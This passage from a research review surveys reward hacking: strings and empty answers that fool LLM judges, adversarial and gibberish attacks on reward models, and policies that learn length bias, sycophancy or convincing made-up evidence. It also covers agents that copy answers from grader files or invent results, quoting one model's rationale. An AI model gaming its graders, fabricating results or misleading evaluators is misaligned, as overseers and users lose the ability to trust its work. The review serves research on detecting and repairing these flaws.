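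|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 | 0.954 | above 0.8 | peaked at 3–4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | no run | no run |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 1.0 | fell to 0% |

Qwen, which had resisted the optimized tokens, was the easier of the two graders for the policy to exploit. The score it gave reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The grader only penalizes mistakes, and that sentence contains no mathematical mistake.

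### Why resisting one attack didn't help against the other

The token attack could only add text to a faulty solution, while the policy wrote the whole answer. Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, so the faulty step kept the score low whatever the attack added. The policy could leave out that step and all the others. The attack's failure therefore doesn't show that high-scoring bad answers are hard to find for Qwen, because the attack couldn't produce the easiest one, an answer with no steps.

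That answer was probably also easy to reach by gradually shortening solutions. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of looking correct to the grader. A ten-step solution then has a 35% chance of getting through without a flagged mistake, a three-step solution 73%, and a one-step solution 90%. Each step removed raises the expected score, so a policy that follows the reward will keep shortening. Tiwari and colleagues did not publish this calculation or track how the policy reached the answer, but it would explain why the collapse was so fast.

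The exploit also required only a small change to the policy. Language models often open a solution with a sentence of this kind, so the policy only had to learn to stop there. If the base policy did that once in a million answers, doing it every time would require a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base policy, far less than reproducing a long string of improbable tokens would.

Reinforcement learning and adversarial attacks both succeeded against the small Skywork model. The attack's optimized strings consisted mostly of mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting tokens, while the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the grader responds more to fluent mathematical prose than to valid reasoning. The two methods may well have found the same weakness, but the researchers didn't check whether the policy's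 answers contained anything like the optimized strings.

Part of the policy's gain came from wording. On the 2025 problems, the base policy's answers scored 0.246 and the trained policy's scored 0.641. Rephrasing the trained policy's answers while keeping the mathematics lowered their score to 0.472, which removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In the static test, rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02. This suggests that the policy had found phrasings that the grader overrates and that rewording ordinary solutions doesn't reveal. The other 57% of the gain can't be counted as better reasoning either, since the policy still solved almost none of the problems it trained on.

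The experiment is small. Each attack used eight solutions for optimization and eight for testing. The problems were very hard for the weak policy, so it had almost no way to raise its score by solving them. A policy that could already solve half of the problems might have improved for some time before an exploit became the easier option. Nobody ran reinforcement learning against the larger Skywork model, so it is unknown whether that model's partial resistance to token attacks would have carried over to training. The results do show that a single attack, restricted to one form of input, poorly predicts what training will do.

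### An exploit that training found first

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), training exposed a grader's flaw before the researchers attacked it, the reverse of the usual order. They were training a policy with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, which saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking correct.

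That last opener is nearly identical to the sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' policy settled on, although the two graders were of different kinds. Policies naturally converge on openers because such sentences already begin many good answers and make no claims that could be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues then used the exploit as an attack, submitting ten such strings, including a blank space and a lone colon, as complete answers to questions from five benchmarks. On average, the Qwen judge accepted 67% of these answers, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters 81%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Some individual rates were much higher than the averages. Claude 4 accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 58% of the questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The Qwen judge agreed with human graders on ordinary answers almost as well as GPT-4o did, so its accuracy on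 those answers gave no sign of this weakness.

A judge may accept a blank response even when it has the reference answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on such judges, attributes this to a tendency to solve the question independently instead of evaluating the response, which grows stronger in larger models. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the Qwen judge's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic problems and from 79% to 3% on MATH. It fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-domain questions, so this can't be the whole explanation. Among Qwen judges, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, was fooled least often, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with those of human graders. Judges with 7 billion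 to 14 billion parameters offered the best balance between accuracy and resistance, and the 32-billion and 72-billion models were fooled more often than those. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts helped in some cases and made things worse in others.

### Vulnerable judges that policies didn't exploit

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) provide the clearest comparison for language-model judges because they measured attack success and training outcomes separately. To find attack strings that a policy might plausibly write, they searched without gradients. They gave a judge the question and the start of a solution, had it predict the next few tokens, and tested which of the likeliest continuations made it accept a wrong answer.

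The strings Li and colleagues found had a perplexity between 1 and 100, whereas gradient-based attacks typically produce strings with a perplexity of a million or more. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so a string of five tokens has a negative log-probability of about 23 nats at perplexity 100 and about 69 nats at perplexity one million. Their strings are therefore much closer to what a policy writes, although Li and colleagues measured perplexity with the model that generated the strings, not with the policy in training.

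For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, replacing wrong answers with the most effective of these strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions it had previously marked wrong. For a Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters, the figure was 100% on every dataset. Adding the strings to the end of a wrong solution was much less effective, fooling the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time and Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics judge, 58% of the time.

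In the training runs, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on 500 MATH problems without being shown any attack strings. A run counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

| Judge | Wrong MATH answers that some attack string flipped | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 billion | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99% | no collapse |
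| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

Omni-Judge was almost completely vulnerable to the attack, but the policy never found this weakness. Most of the strings that fooled it imitated the hidden markers that separate speakers in a chat, which a small policy solving algebra problems is unlikely to write. General-Verifier rejected the attack strings, but every training run against it quickly collapsed. The policy produced truncated solutions with no final answer, and the verifier generated an answer itself while scoring them and then approved it. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen grader also withstood attack but failed quickly in training.

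The zero for General-Verifier doesn't prove that it is robust. Li and colleagues took the attack strings from other judges instead of searching against General-Verifier directly, and strings imitating chat markers did fool it on 32% of MATH questions. Zhao and colleagues had also found that a judge of the same name accepted a blank space on 67% of MATH questions. Differences in the prompt may explain the conflicting results. If so, even a static measure of robustness depends on details that a developer could change without noticing.

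Where the policy exploited the Qwen judge, it mostly wrote empty answers, which the attack pool had not been built around. Across 20 runs on two datasets, the judges wrongly accepted 13,190 answers, and 88% of them were completely empty. The policy also wrote a small number of strings like those the attack had found. On MATH, 33 answers repeated the word "Assistant", and on the arithmetic problems, more than 200 resembled a system prompt.

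The same judge accepted the single word "Okay," in place of 85% of wrong MATH answers, yet half of the runs did not collapse. Since the runs differed only in their random seeds, chance seems to play a large part in whether a policy finds an exploit early enough for training to amplify it. In three runs with a more capable 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers, which is below the threshold for collapse. That policy solved more of the problems, so exploiting the judge's mistakes could add less to its reward.

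### A policy trained to fool the reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* provides the missing control for reward models that score open-ended answers. Researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech trained one policy to fool a reward model and another only to maximize its score, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran the second for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

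The adversarial policy needed a specially designed reward. If the target model's score for an answer was above the base policy's average for that prompt, the reward was that score minus 8 to 12 times another reward model's score. Otherwise, the policy received a large penalty. This pushed it toward answers that the target scored highly and the other model scored very low. An attack succeeded if the target and the gold standard ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders.

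In a synthetic setting with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, the adversarial policy succeeded on 99% of prompts and the over-optimized policy on 8%. On a stricter test, which required an answer to score above average on the target model and nearly two standard deviations below average on the gold model, the rates were 93% and 3%. The researchers then attacked three leading public reward models and had people compare the answers.

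| Target reward model | Success of over-optimized policy | Success of adversarial policy | What the adversarial policy exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 20% | 100% | answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | answers without punctuation |

The over-optimized policy mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Although it had been trained well past its best point against models with flaws as gross as these, it had not found those flaws. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* is therefore good evidence that ordinary training does not work like a worst-case search, at least for the length of training tested.

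Reinforcement learning reliably reached terrible answers only when the objective heavily penalized answers that the other reward model scored as decent. When the researchers weighted both reward models equally, so that the policy was rewarded for the difference between their scores, success on the strict test fell from 93% to 16%. The comparison somewhat favors the attack, because the researchers drew four adversarial answers per prompt and kept the one on which the reward models disagreed most.

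The attack method relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it can't find errors that both share. Those shared errors may be the ones that matter in ordinary training. Among the base policy's own answers, disagreement had almost no relation to quality, with a correlation of −0.05, compared with −0.70 among adversarial answers. Disagreement can therefore flag bizarre outputs but may miss the moderate errors that a policy encounters first. The flaws were also specific to each model. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to others, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other.

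### Reinforcement learning that starts from gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find nonsense strings that fool reward models if it is given a different starting point. The policy wrote ordinary text, a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary replaced every token with another one, and the reward model scored the result. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty and needed only the scores.

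The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points. Before training, the scrambled answers averaged −18.2, and about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, they averaged 43.8, and all 800 test answers scored higher than GPT-5's. One of them, submitted as a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, was a jumble of foreign words, punctuation and programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule". On the Bradley–Terry scale, the average lead of 26.3 points means odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the scrambled answer.

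Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4, so the policy had learned specific nonsense patterns that scored well. Such patterns can be narrow. In a variant of the attack that replaced the scrambling with a policy that used a different tokenizer, answers scored more than 30 points at the full 2,048 tokens but around 7 when the researchers cut them off at 1,792.

This weakens one reason for expecting reinforcement learning to stay among ordinary flaws. Reward can keep rising along a path through nonsense, and a standard algorithm can follow that path. But because of the scrambling, the reward model received gibberish from the first batch, whereas an ordinary policy starts with readable text, far from such nonsense. Even if an ordinary policy gave every token of a 2,048-token nonsense answer a generous probability of one in ten, the answer would have a base probability of about e^−4,700. With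 a KL penalty of λ = 1, it would need a score lead of thousands of points to become common, and the actual lead was 26 points. Without a penalty that barrier is gone, and the relevant control would be the same training run without the scrambling, which Zhang, Huo and colleagues didn't run.

### Repairing what an attack finds

Fixing the flaws that adversarial attacks reveal appears to make reinforcement learning safer, which suggests that attacks and training exploit at least some related flaws.

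*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with a rejected adversarial answer and a preferred, decent answer from the base policy, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The best gold reward in the synthetic setting rose only slightly, so the main gain was longer safe training. The procedure took three times as much computing as normal RLHF, and adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

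The gain doesn't prove that ordinary policies had been exploiting missing punctuation or repeated prompts. Another method, which adds pairs whose rejected answer was written for a different prompt, was also competitive, though training with it was less stable. Both kinds of data teach a reward model to give low scores to text unlike the good answers it has seen, which may delay the decline.

Retraining judges had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as incorrect and added them to a judge's training data. The new judge accepted the ten test strings, which included bare punctuation marks, 0.1% of the time on average, although none of the ten was in the added data. It agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

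Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge on strings from their attack and realistic wrong answers, then tested it in training. None of the ten MATH runs collapsed, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. Accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74 across the two datasets, even though the policy had discovered that exploit by itself. An attack can apparently uncover the same weakness as a policy, in this case a tendency to approve answers with nothing in them, without producing the string the policy will use. The repair wasn't complete, since in two of the ten MATH runs the answers had still shrunk to fewer than 30 words on average by the end.

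## What exploits of preference models has training actually produced?

An attack shows that a grader has a flaw, but researchers have to look at ordinary training to learn which flaws a policy finds without help. For reward models trained on preferences, documented cases include overlong answers, needless apologies, flattery, convincing wrong answers and, in robotics, following the instruction on the wrong object.

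The cases differ in where the exploit came from. Most were habits that the base policy already had and that training made more common. A few were outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In others, the reward model accurately imitated human raters who were wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts exploits by the part of the system they target, from surface features of the text to the tools and test files around the model. The survey describes surface features as the most common target, with verbosity and sycophancy as examples. Sorting by origin is more useful for judging whether training resembles worst-case search, because such a search ignores how often the base policy would produce an output.

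### Longer answers

Researchers had known since the first summarization experiments that RLHF makes outputs longer, but most treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement the added length explained. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three sets of preferences. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the trained policies' answers with the base policy's.

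| | Web questions, human labels | Technical questions, upvotes | Dialogue, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the base policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
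| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted outputs into 20-token bins and compared scores within each bin before and after training. On the web questions, answers of a given length scored almost no better after training, though the trained answers were so long that their lengths barely overlapped with the base policy's. In a run with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, still only 15% of the gain was unrelated to length.

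The reward models learned a strong preference for longer answers from a weak pattern in the data. In the web-question data, the longer answer won only 56% of the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues tracked each reward model's confidence during training and found it close to zero on most pairs. The longer answer had usually won in the pairs the model got right with confidence, and the model's confident mistakes usually came from picking the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one.

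The policies in the last row of the table were trained without a reward model. Their reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target length, and their win rates with simulated annotators were about the same as those of the ordinary RLHF policies. Length alone doesn't explain those win rates, since choosing the longest of eight base-policy answers won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with useful detail.

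It is hard to say how much this exploit reduced quality. The longer answers had better win rates, but the researchers warn that the simulated annotators may also favour length. The clearest sign of lost quality comes from the technical questions, where the researchers balanced the preference data so that longer answers did not win more often. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the base policy's, and still beat the ordinary RLHF policy's 57% of the time. The same fix failed on the other two datasets. Tripling the KL penalty shortened the web answers but made all three policies worse than ordinary RLHF, and none of the changes to the training algorithm brought answers back to their starting length.

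Newer reward models seem to depend less on length. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two policies against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates with and without a correction for length. The Qwen policy's answers grew by 43%, while its raw win rate rose by 10.2 points and its length-controlled win rate by 6.4. The Llama policy's answers grew by 15%, and its raw and length-controlled win rates rose by 7.6 and 5.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after the correction, although this measure differs from Singhal and colleagues' bins.

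The base policy's answers already varied in length, and training pushed them in the direction that scored better. None of this looks like a search for the reward model's worst error. Even against a Skywork model the same size as the one Zhang, Huo and colleagues fooled with gibberish, ordinary training produced longer answers that were also better.

### Apologies and flattery

Huang and colleagues also describe a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until the run collapsed, which revealed the problem. They present this as an illustration and give no figure for the quality lost. Chat models apologize fairly often without such training, so the policy probably only had to strengthen an existing tendency.

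The proposed remedy feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and keeps updating the layers that produce the score. This raised the length-controlled win rates by another 2.9 and 6.1 points over ordinary training, while the policies moved further from the base policy. However, the updates use no new human judgements. From each group of eight answers, the method labels the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the reward model overrates an apology, that apology may enter the data as the preferred answer, so it is unclear how the update would correct this kind of error.

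Sycophancy is harder to notice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, and that people sometimes approve flawed answers because the answers agree with them. The reward model then learns to favor agreement. The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after the model became conspicuously flattering.

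Training can increase sycophancy even when the reward model scores honest corrections higher. The reweighting formula for the KL-penalized optimum also applies to a whole type of answer c, using the average of exp(r/λ) within that type. When the penalty is strong, exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, which gives

π*(c) ≈ π₀(c) × [1 + (average score of c − average score of all answers)/λ]

Under light optimization, a type of answer becomes more common whenever it scores above the base policy's average score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* identifies this condition for sycophantic answers. The table applies the exact formula to an invented prompt in which the user states a false belief. Agreeing scores 1, correcting the user scores 1.2, and a vague answer scores 0.

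| Penalty strength λ | Agrees | Corrects | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 48.8% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 62.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 22.8% | 76.1% | 1.0% |

As the penalty weakens, agreement and correction both grow at first because they replace vague answers. A developer who tracked only how often the policy corrected false beliefs would see steady progress. Weakening the penalty further reduces agreement only because this reward model scores correction slightly higher. If it scored agreement higher, agreement would eventually take over. The policy doesn't need to find any new behavior in either case.

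### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The same arithmetic applies in robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that estimate from camera footage whether a robot has followed an instruction. One of these, Robometer, takes eight frames of an attempt and returns a probability of success. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's score as the reward. They compared the resulting policy with policies trained on other rewards, including the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete.

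| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1% of the time. Training on the reward models roughly doubled how often it opened the upper drawer. The problem carried over to a physical robot arm. Policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the base policy and 10.0% for policies trained on true completion.

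Two common checks would have missed the problem. Task success rose during training, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For failures that opened the wrong drawer, that figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which Robometer easily scored lower. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher. It had learned to recognize a drawer being opened but not which drawer the instruction meant.

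On average, Robometer scored successes at 0.64, wrong-drawer failures at 0.61 and all attempts at 0.32. Because successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above average, training should have made both more common, and it did. Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training. Developers score a few hundred attempts by the base policy and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It needs at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, but developers have to know in advance which kind of failure to look for.

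In a second task, whether the policy exploited the reward model's flaw depended on where the cubes started. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube sat nearby. The reward model, Robometer, tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube it was. When the decoy started there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the red cube started there instead, wrong stacks fell to zero.

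Moving from 20% to 69% could in principle require a KL divergence of as little as 0.56 nats. Training made a common mistake more common, whereas a worst-case search could have found high-scoring attempts that no robot of this kind would make. More intense optimization did more harm. In a simplified setup, where the policy only chose which of 24 fixed noise inputs to feed to a frozen network, one algorithm concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs. Wrong-drawer failures then came to dominate, and success fell in both runs.

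Optimizing more gently only slowed the problem, because wrong-drawer failures grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint. Changing the reward worked. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, re-rendered the frames and had Robometer score them. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This fix works only in training where a simulator can reset the scene.

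### When the raters are wrong

The simulator in the robot experiments recorded what actually happened, but raters may be wrong about difficult questions, and a reward model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce their mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training in such cases makes errors harder for people to catch.

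In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against either of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. The other task was programming, where the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, students had mostly judged programs by writing a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated better with human verdicts (0.59) than passing the full set of tests did (0.49).

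The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task, with three minutes per question, and ten students for the programming task, with ten minutes per program. The students could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which policy had produced each answer. The last column of the table covers only questions that both the base policy and the trained policy got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers people accepted (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
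|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct, yet people accepted more of them. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors didn't come from less effort. Training on true correctness instead improved the policy and made it mislead people far less often, so the problem was the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

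The base policy already made up evidence for wrong answers, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the policy sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and included made-up statistics that convinced people. The trained programming policy wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the base policy's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the base policy's mistake.

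In one respect this is closer to the worry behind the adversary argument, because the flaw lies in the people whose judgement the reward model imitates. But it falls well short of a worst-case search. People rejected between 30% and 52% of the trained policies' wrong answers, and a search for the most persuasive false argument would presumably fool them more often. The policies reached this level by refining something the base policy already did.

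How much quality is lost depends on what counts as quality. Correctness barely changed, but people became less able to tell when the policy was wrong. Overoptimization curves that used human ratings as the gold reward wouldn't show this, because those ratings went up. The evaluators worked under tight time limits and the policies were small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to other settings. Experts with more time might catch more errors, and more capable policies might make errors that are harder to catch.

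### Text that has stopped making sense

The published evidence is less dramatic than the common claim that, without a KL penalty, a language model will find a nonsense phrase that the reward model scores highly and repeat it endlessly. Such repetition would be an extreme case of the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty from their length-only runs, in which the reward was a formula rather than a learned model. On the dialogue data, average length grew from 98 tokens to 163, and the win rate against the base policy fell from 64% to 51%. The win rate fell from 56% to 53% on the web questions and stayed about the same on the technical questions. They suspect that the longer answers had become repetitive.

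The best early example with learned reward models is Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, in which the summaries became pathological when the team optimized too far. The unpenalized run in *Correlated Proxies* also ended far below its base policy. A policy trained without the penalty may not collapse right away, though, since Gao and colleagues' mostly unpenalized runs improved for a long time before declining.

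Repetition is also much easier to reach than other kinds of nonsense, because a language model that has repeated a phrase several times tends to continue. If the first ten repetitions of a word each have a log-probability of −5 nats under the base model and the next 190 each have −0.05, the whole text has a base probability of about e^−60, compared with about e^−1,150 for the 100-token string in the earlier table of exploits. A policy that drifts into nonsense is therefore more likely to end up repeating itself than to write the strings that a gradient search finds.

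Of all the documented exploits, these outputs most resemble the results of a worst-case search, because the reward model's training data contained nothing similar and its scores for them are arbitrary. The resemblance is only in the kind of error, since nobody has shown that the collapsed policies found the highest-scoring nonsense available. These exploits are also the easiest to notice, because anyone who reads a few samples will see that something has gone wrong. The usual response is to stop the run or restore the penalty.

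### Which cases get reported

Exploits that are easy to see are more likely to be reported. Huang and colleagues learned of the apology problem because a run collapsed, and the GPT-4o update became known because its flattery was obvious. Wen and colleagues found convincing errors only because they had an answer key, and Luo and colleagues found wrong-drawer failures because they had defined that failure in advance. Developers who check their models by reading samples can be misled in the same way as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

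Internal measurements may not help with the hidden cases. Wen and colleagues tested the RLHF policy with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Huang and colleagues found that exploiting and ordinary responses produced clearly different activations, but they had sorted the responses by hand, so a person could already recognize these exploits.

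Successful runs are underreported too. A developer whose policy improves without incident has little reason to publish, and a list of exploits doesn't show how many runs produced none. The missing successes make exploitation look more common than it is. Subtle exploits are also missing from the record, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Estimating how often training produces exploits would require a fixed set of runs, all reported and all measured against a standard that the reward model can't influence. Luo and colleagues come close with the 20 runs in their simplified setup, 11 of which increased wrong-object failures. But those runs covered only two tasks, both of which the researchers had built around a tempting wrong object.

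## Do more capable models seek out their grader's flaws deliberately?

Most of the policies in these cases found their exploits by accident, because training reinforced whatever happened to score well. Gao and colleagues expected this in 2022 but warned that their formulas might fail, perhaps suddenly, once policies could manipulate a grader on purpose. Newer models reason at length before they answer, run code and explore the computer systems they work in. Such a model could work out how its grader behaves and choose an output because it will fool the grader. Training would then look much more like the adversary in the argument about broken rewards.

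Most of the evidence concerns coded graders, such as test suites and automatic scorers. A model can often inspect or try out a coded grader while it works, which it normally can't do with a reward model, so the findings don't transfer directly to RLHF.

### Sudden changes in simulated tasks

The warning about sudden failure already had some support. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulators of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand and paired each with a true reward. They then varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

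For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true reward depended on journey times, but the proxy used the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. Average journey times got worse because the stopped car never arrived.

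In most tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated even for the trained agents, so checking the correlation would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

These networks did not reason about the reward. A larger network could represent a strategy that a smaller one couldn't. The researchers trained the networks from scratch, so nothing kept the agents close to sensible behaviour. Two of the five declines depend on a debatable choice of true reward. For example, the larger insulin networks reduced the patient's health risk more than the smaller ones did, but the researchers counted this as worse because the true reward was the cost to the patient. In the Atari game, larger agents did better on both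 rewards.

### Models that write the exploit into their reasoning

Language models that reason in text leave more direct evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take a shortcut when they could do the work honestly. Thirteen models worked as agents on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The agents could access some of the grader's files, as in many public benchmarks. An agent could cheat by copying an answer from one of these files, inventing a result that would pass a shallow check, or changing how the benchmark measured its performance. The instructions did not mention cheating or evaluation. Thaman also gave each model harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat.

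| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models started from the same pretrained network. Their developers then trained V3 mainly to imitate good answers and R1-Zero entirely by reinforcement learning. Chance can't explain the difference in exploit rates, since the 95% intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. But the two training procedures differed in several ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as evidence that exploits are associated with reinforcement learning, not as a clean test of whether it causes them.

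When models showed their reasoning, they gave an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits. In one run, R1-Zero invented accuracy figures for a model it had never trained, and in its reasoning it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman concludes that models often treat exploits as ordinary problem-solving. The choice was deliberate in that the model described the check and picked an action that would pass it, but the model may not have seen itself as cheating. The other 28% had no stated rationale, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed them.

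*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, published in 2026, used direct questions and other measures to test whether models could predict what a flawed evaluator would accept and explain how to exploit it. At the end of training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 on the direct measure and had an exploit rate of 8%. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned versions scored between 0.68 and 0.82, and base versions scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The researchers describe a threshold in model size, though only one model lay below it. They also suggest that safety training can partly stop a model from exploiting an evaluator even when it can explain how to.

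*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. It compared two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with versions of each trained to exploit their rewards. The trained versions responded more strongly to such beliefs on the coding-style tests, and the increase was much larger for gpt-oss-120b. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had separately found that this model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. Practice at exploiting graders may therefore teach a model to pay attention to graders in general. Thaman cites a 2025 Anthropic study consistent with this, which found that a model that learned to exploit its coding environments during training could go on to behave deceptively or resemble a saboteur in some other tests.

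### Cheating on capability tests

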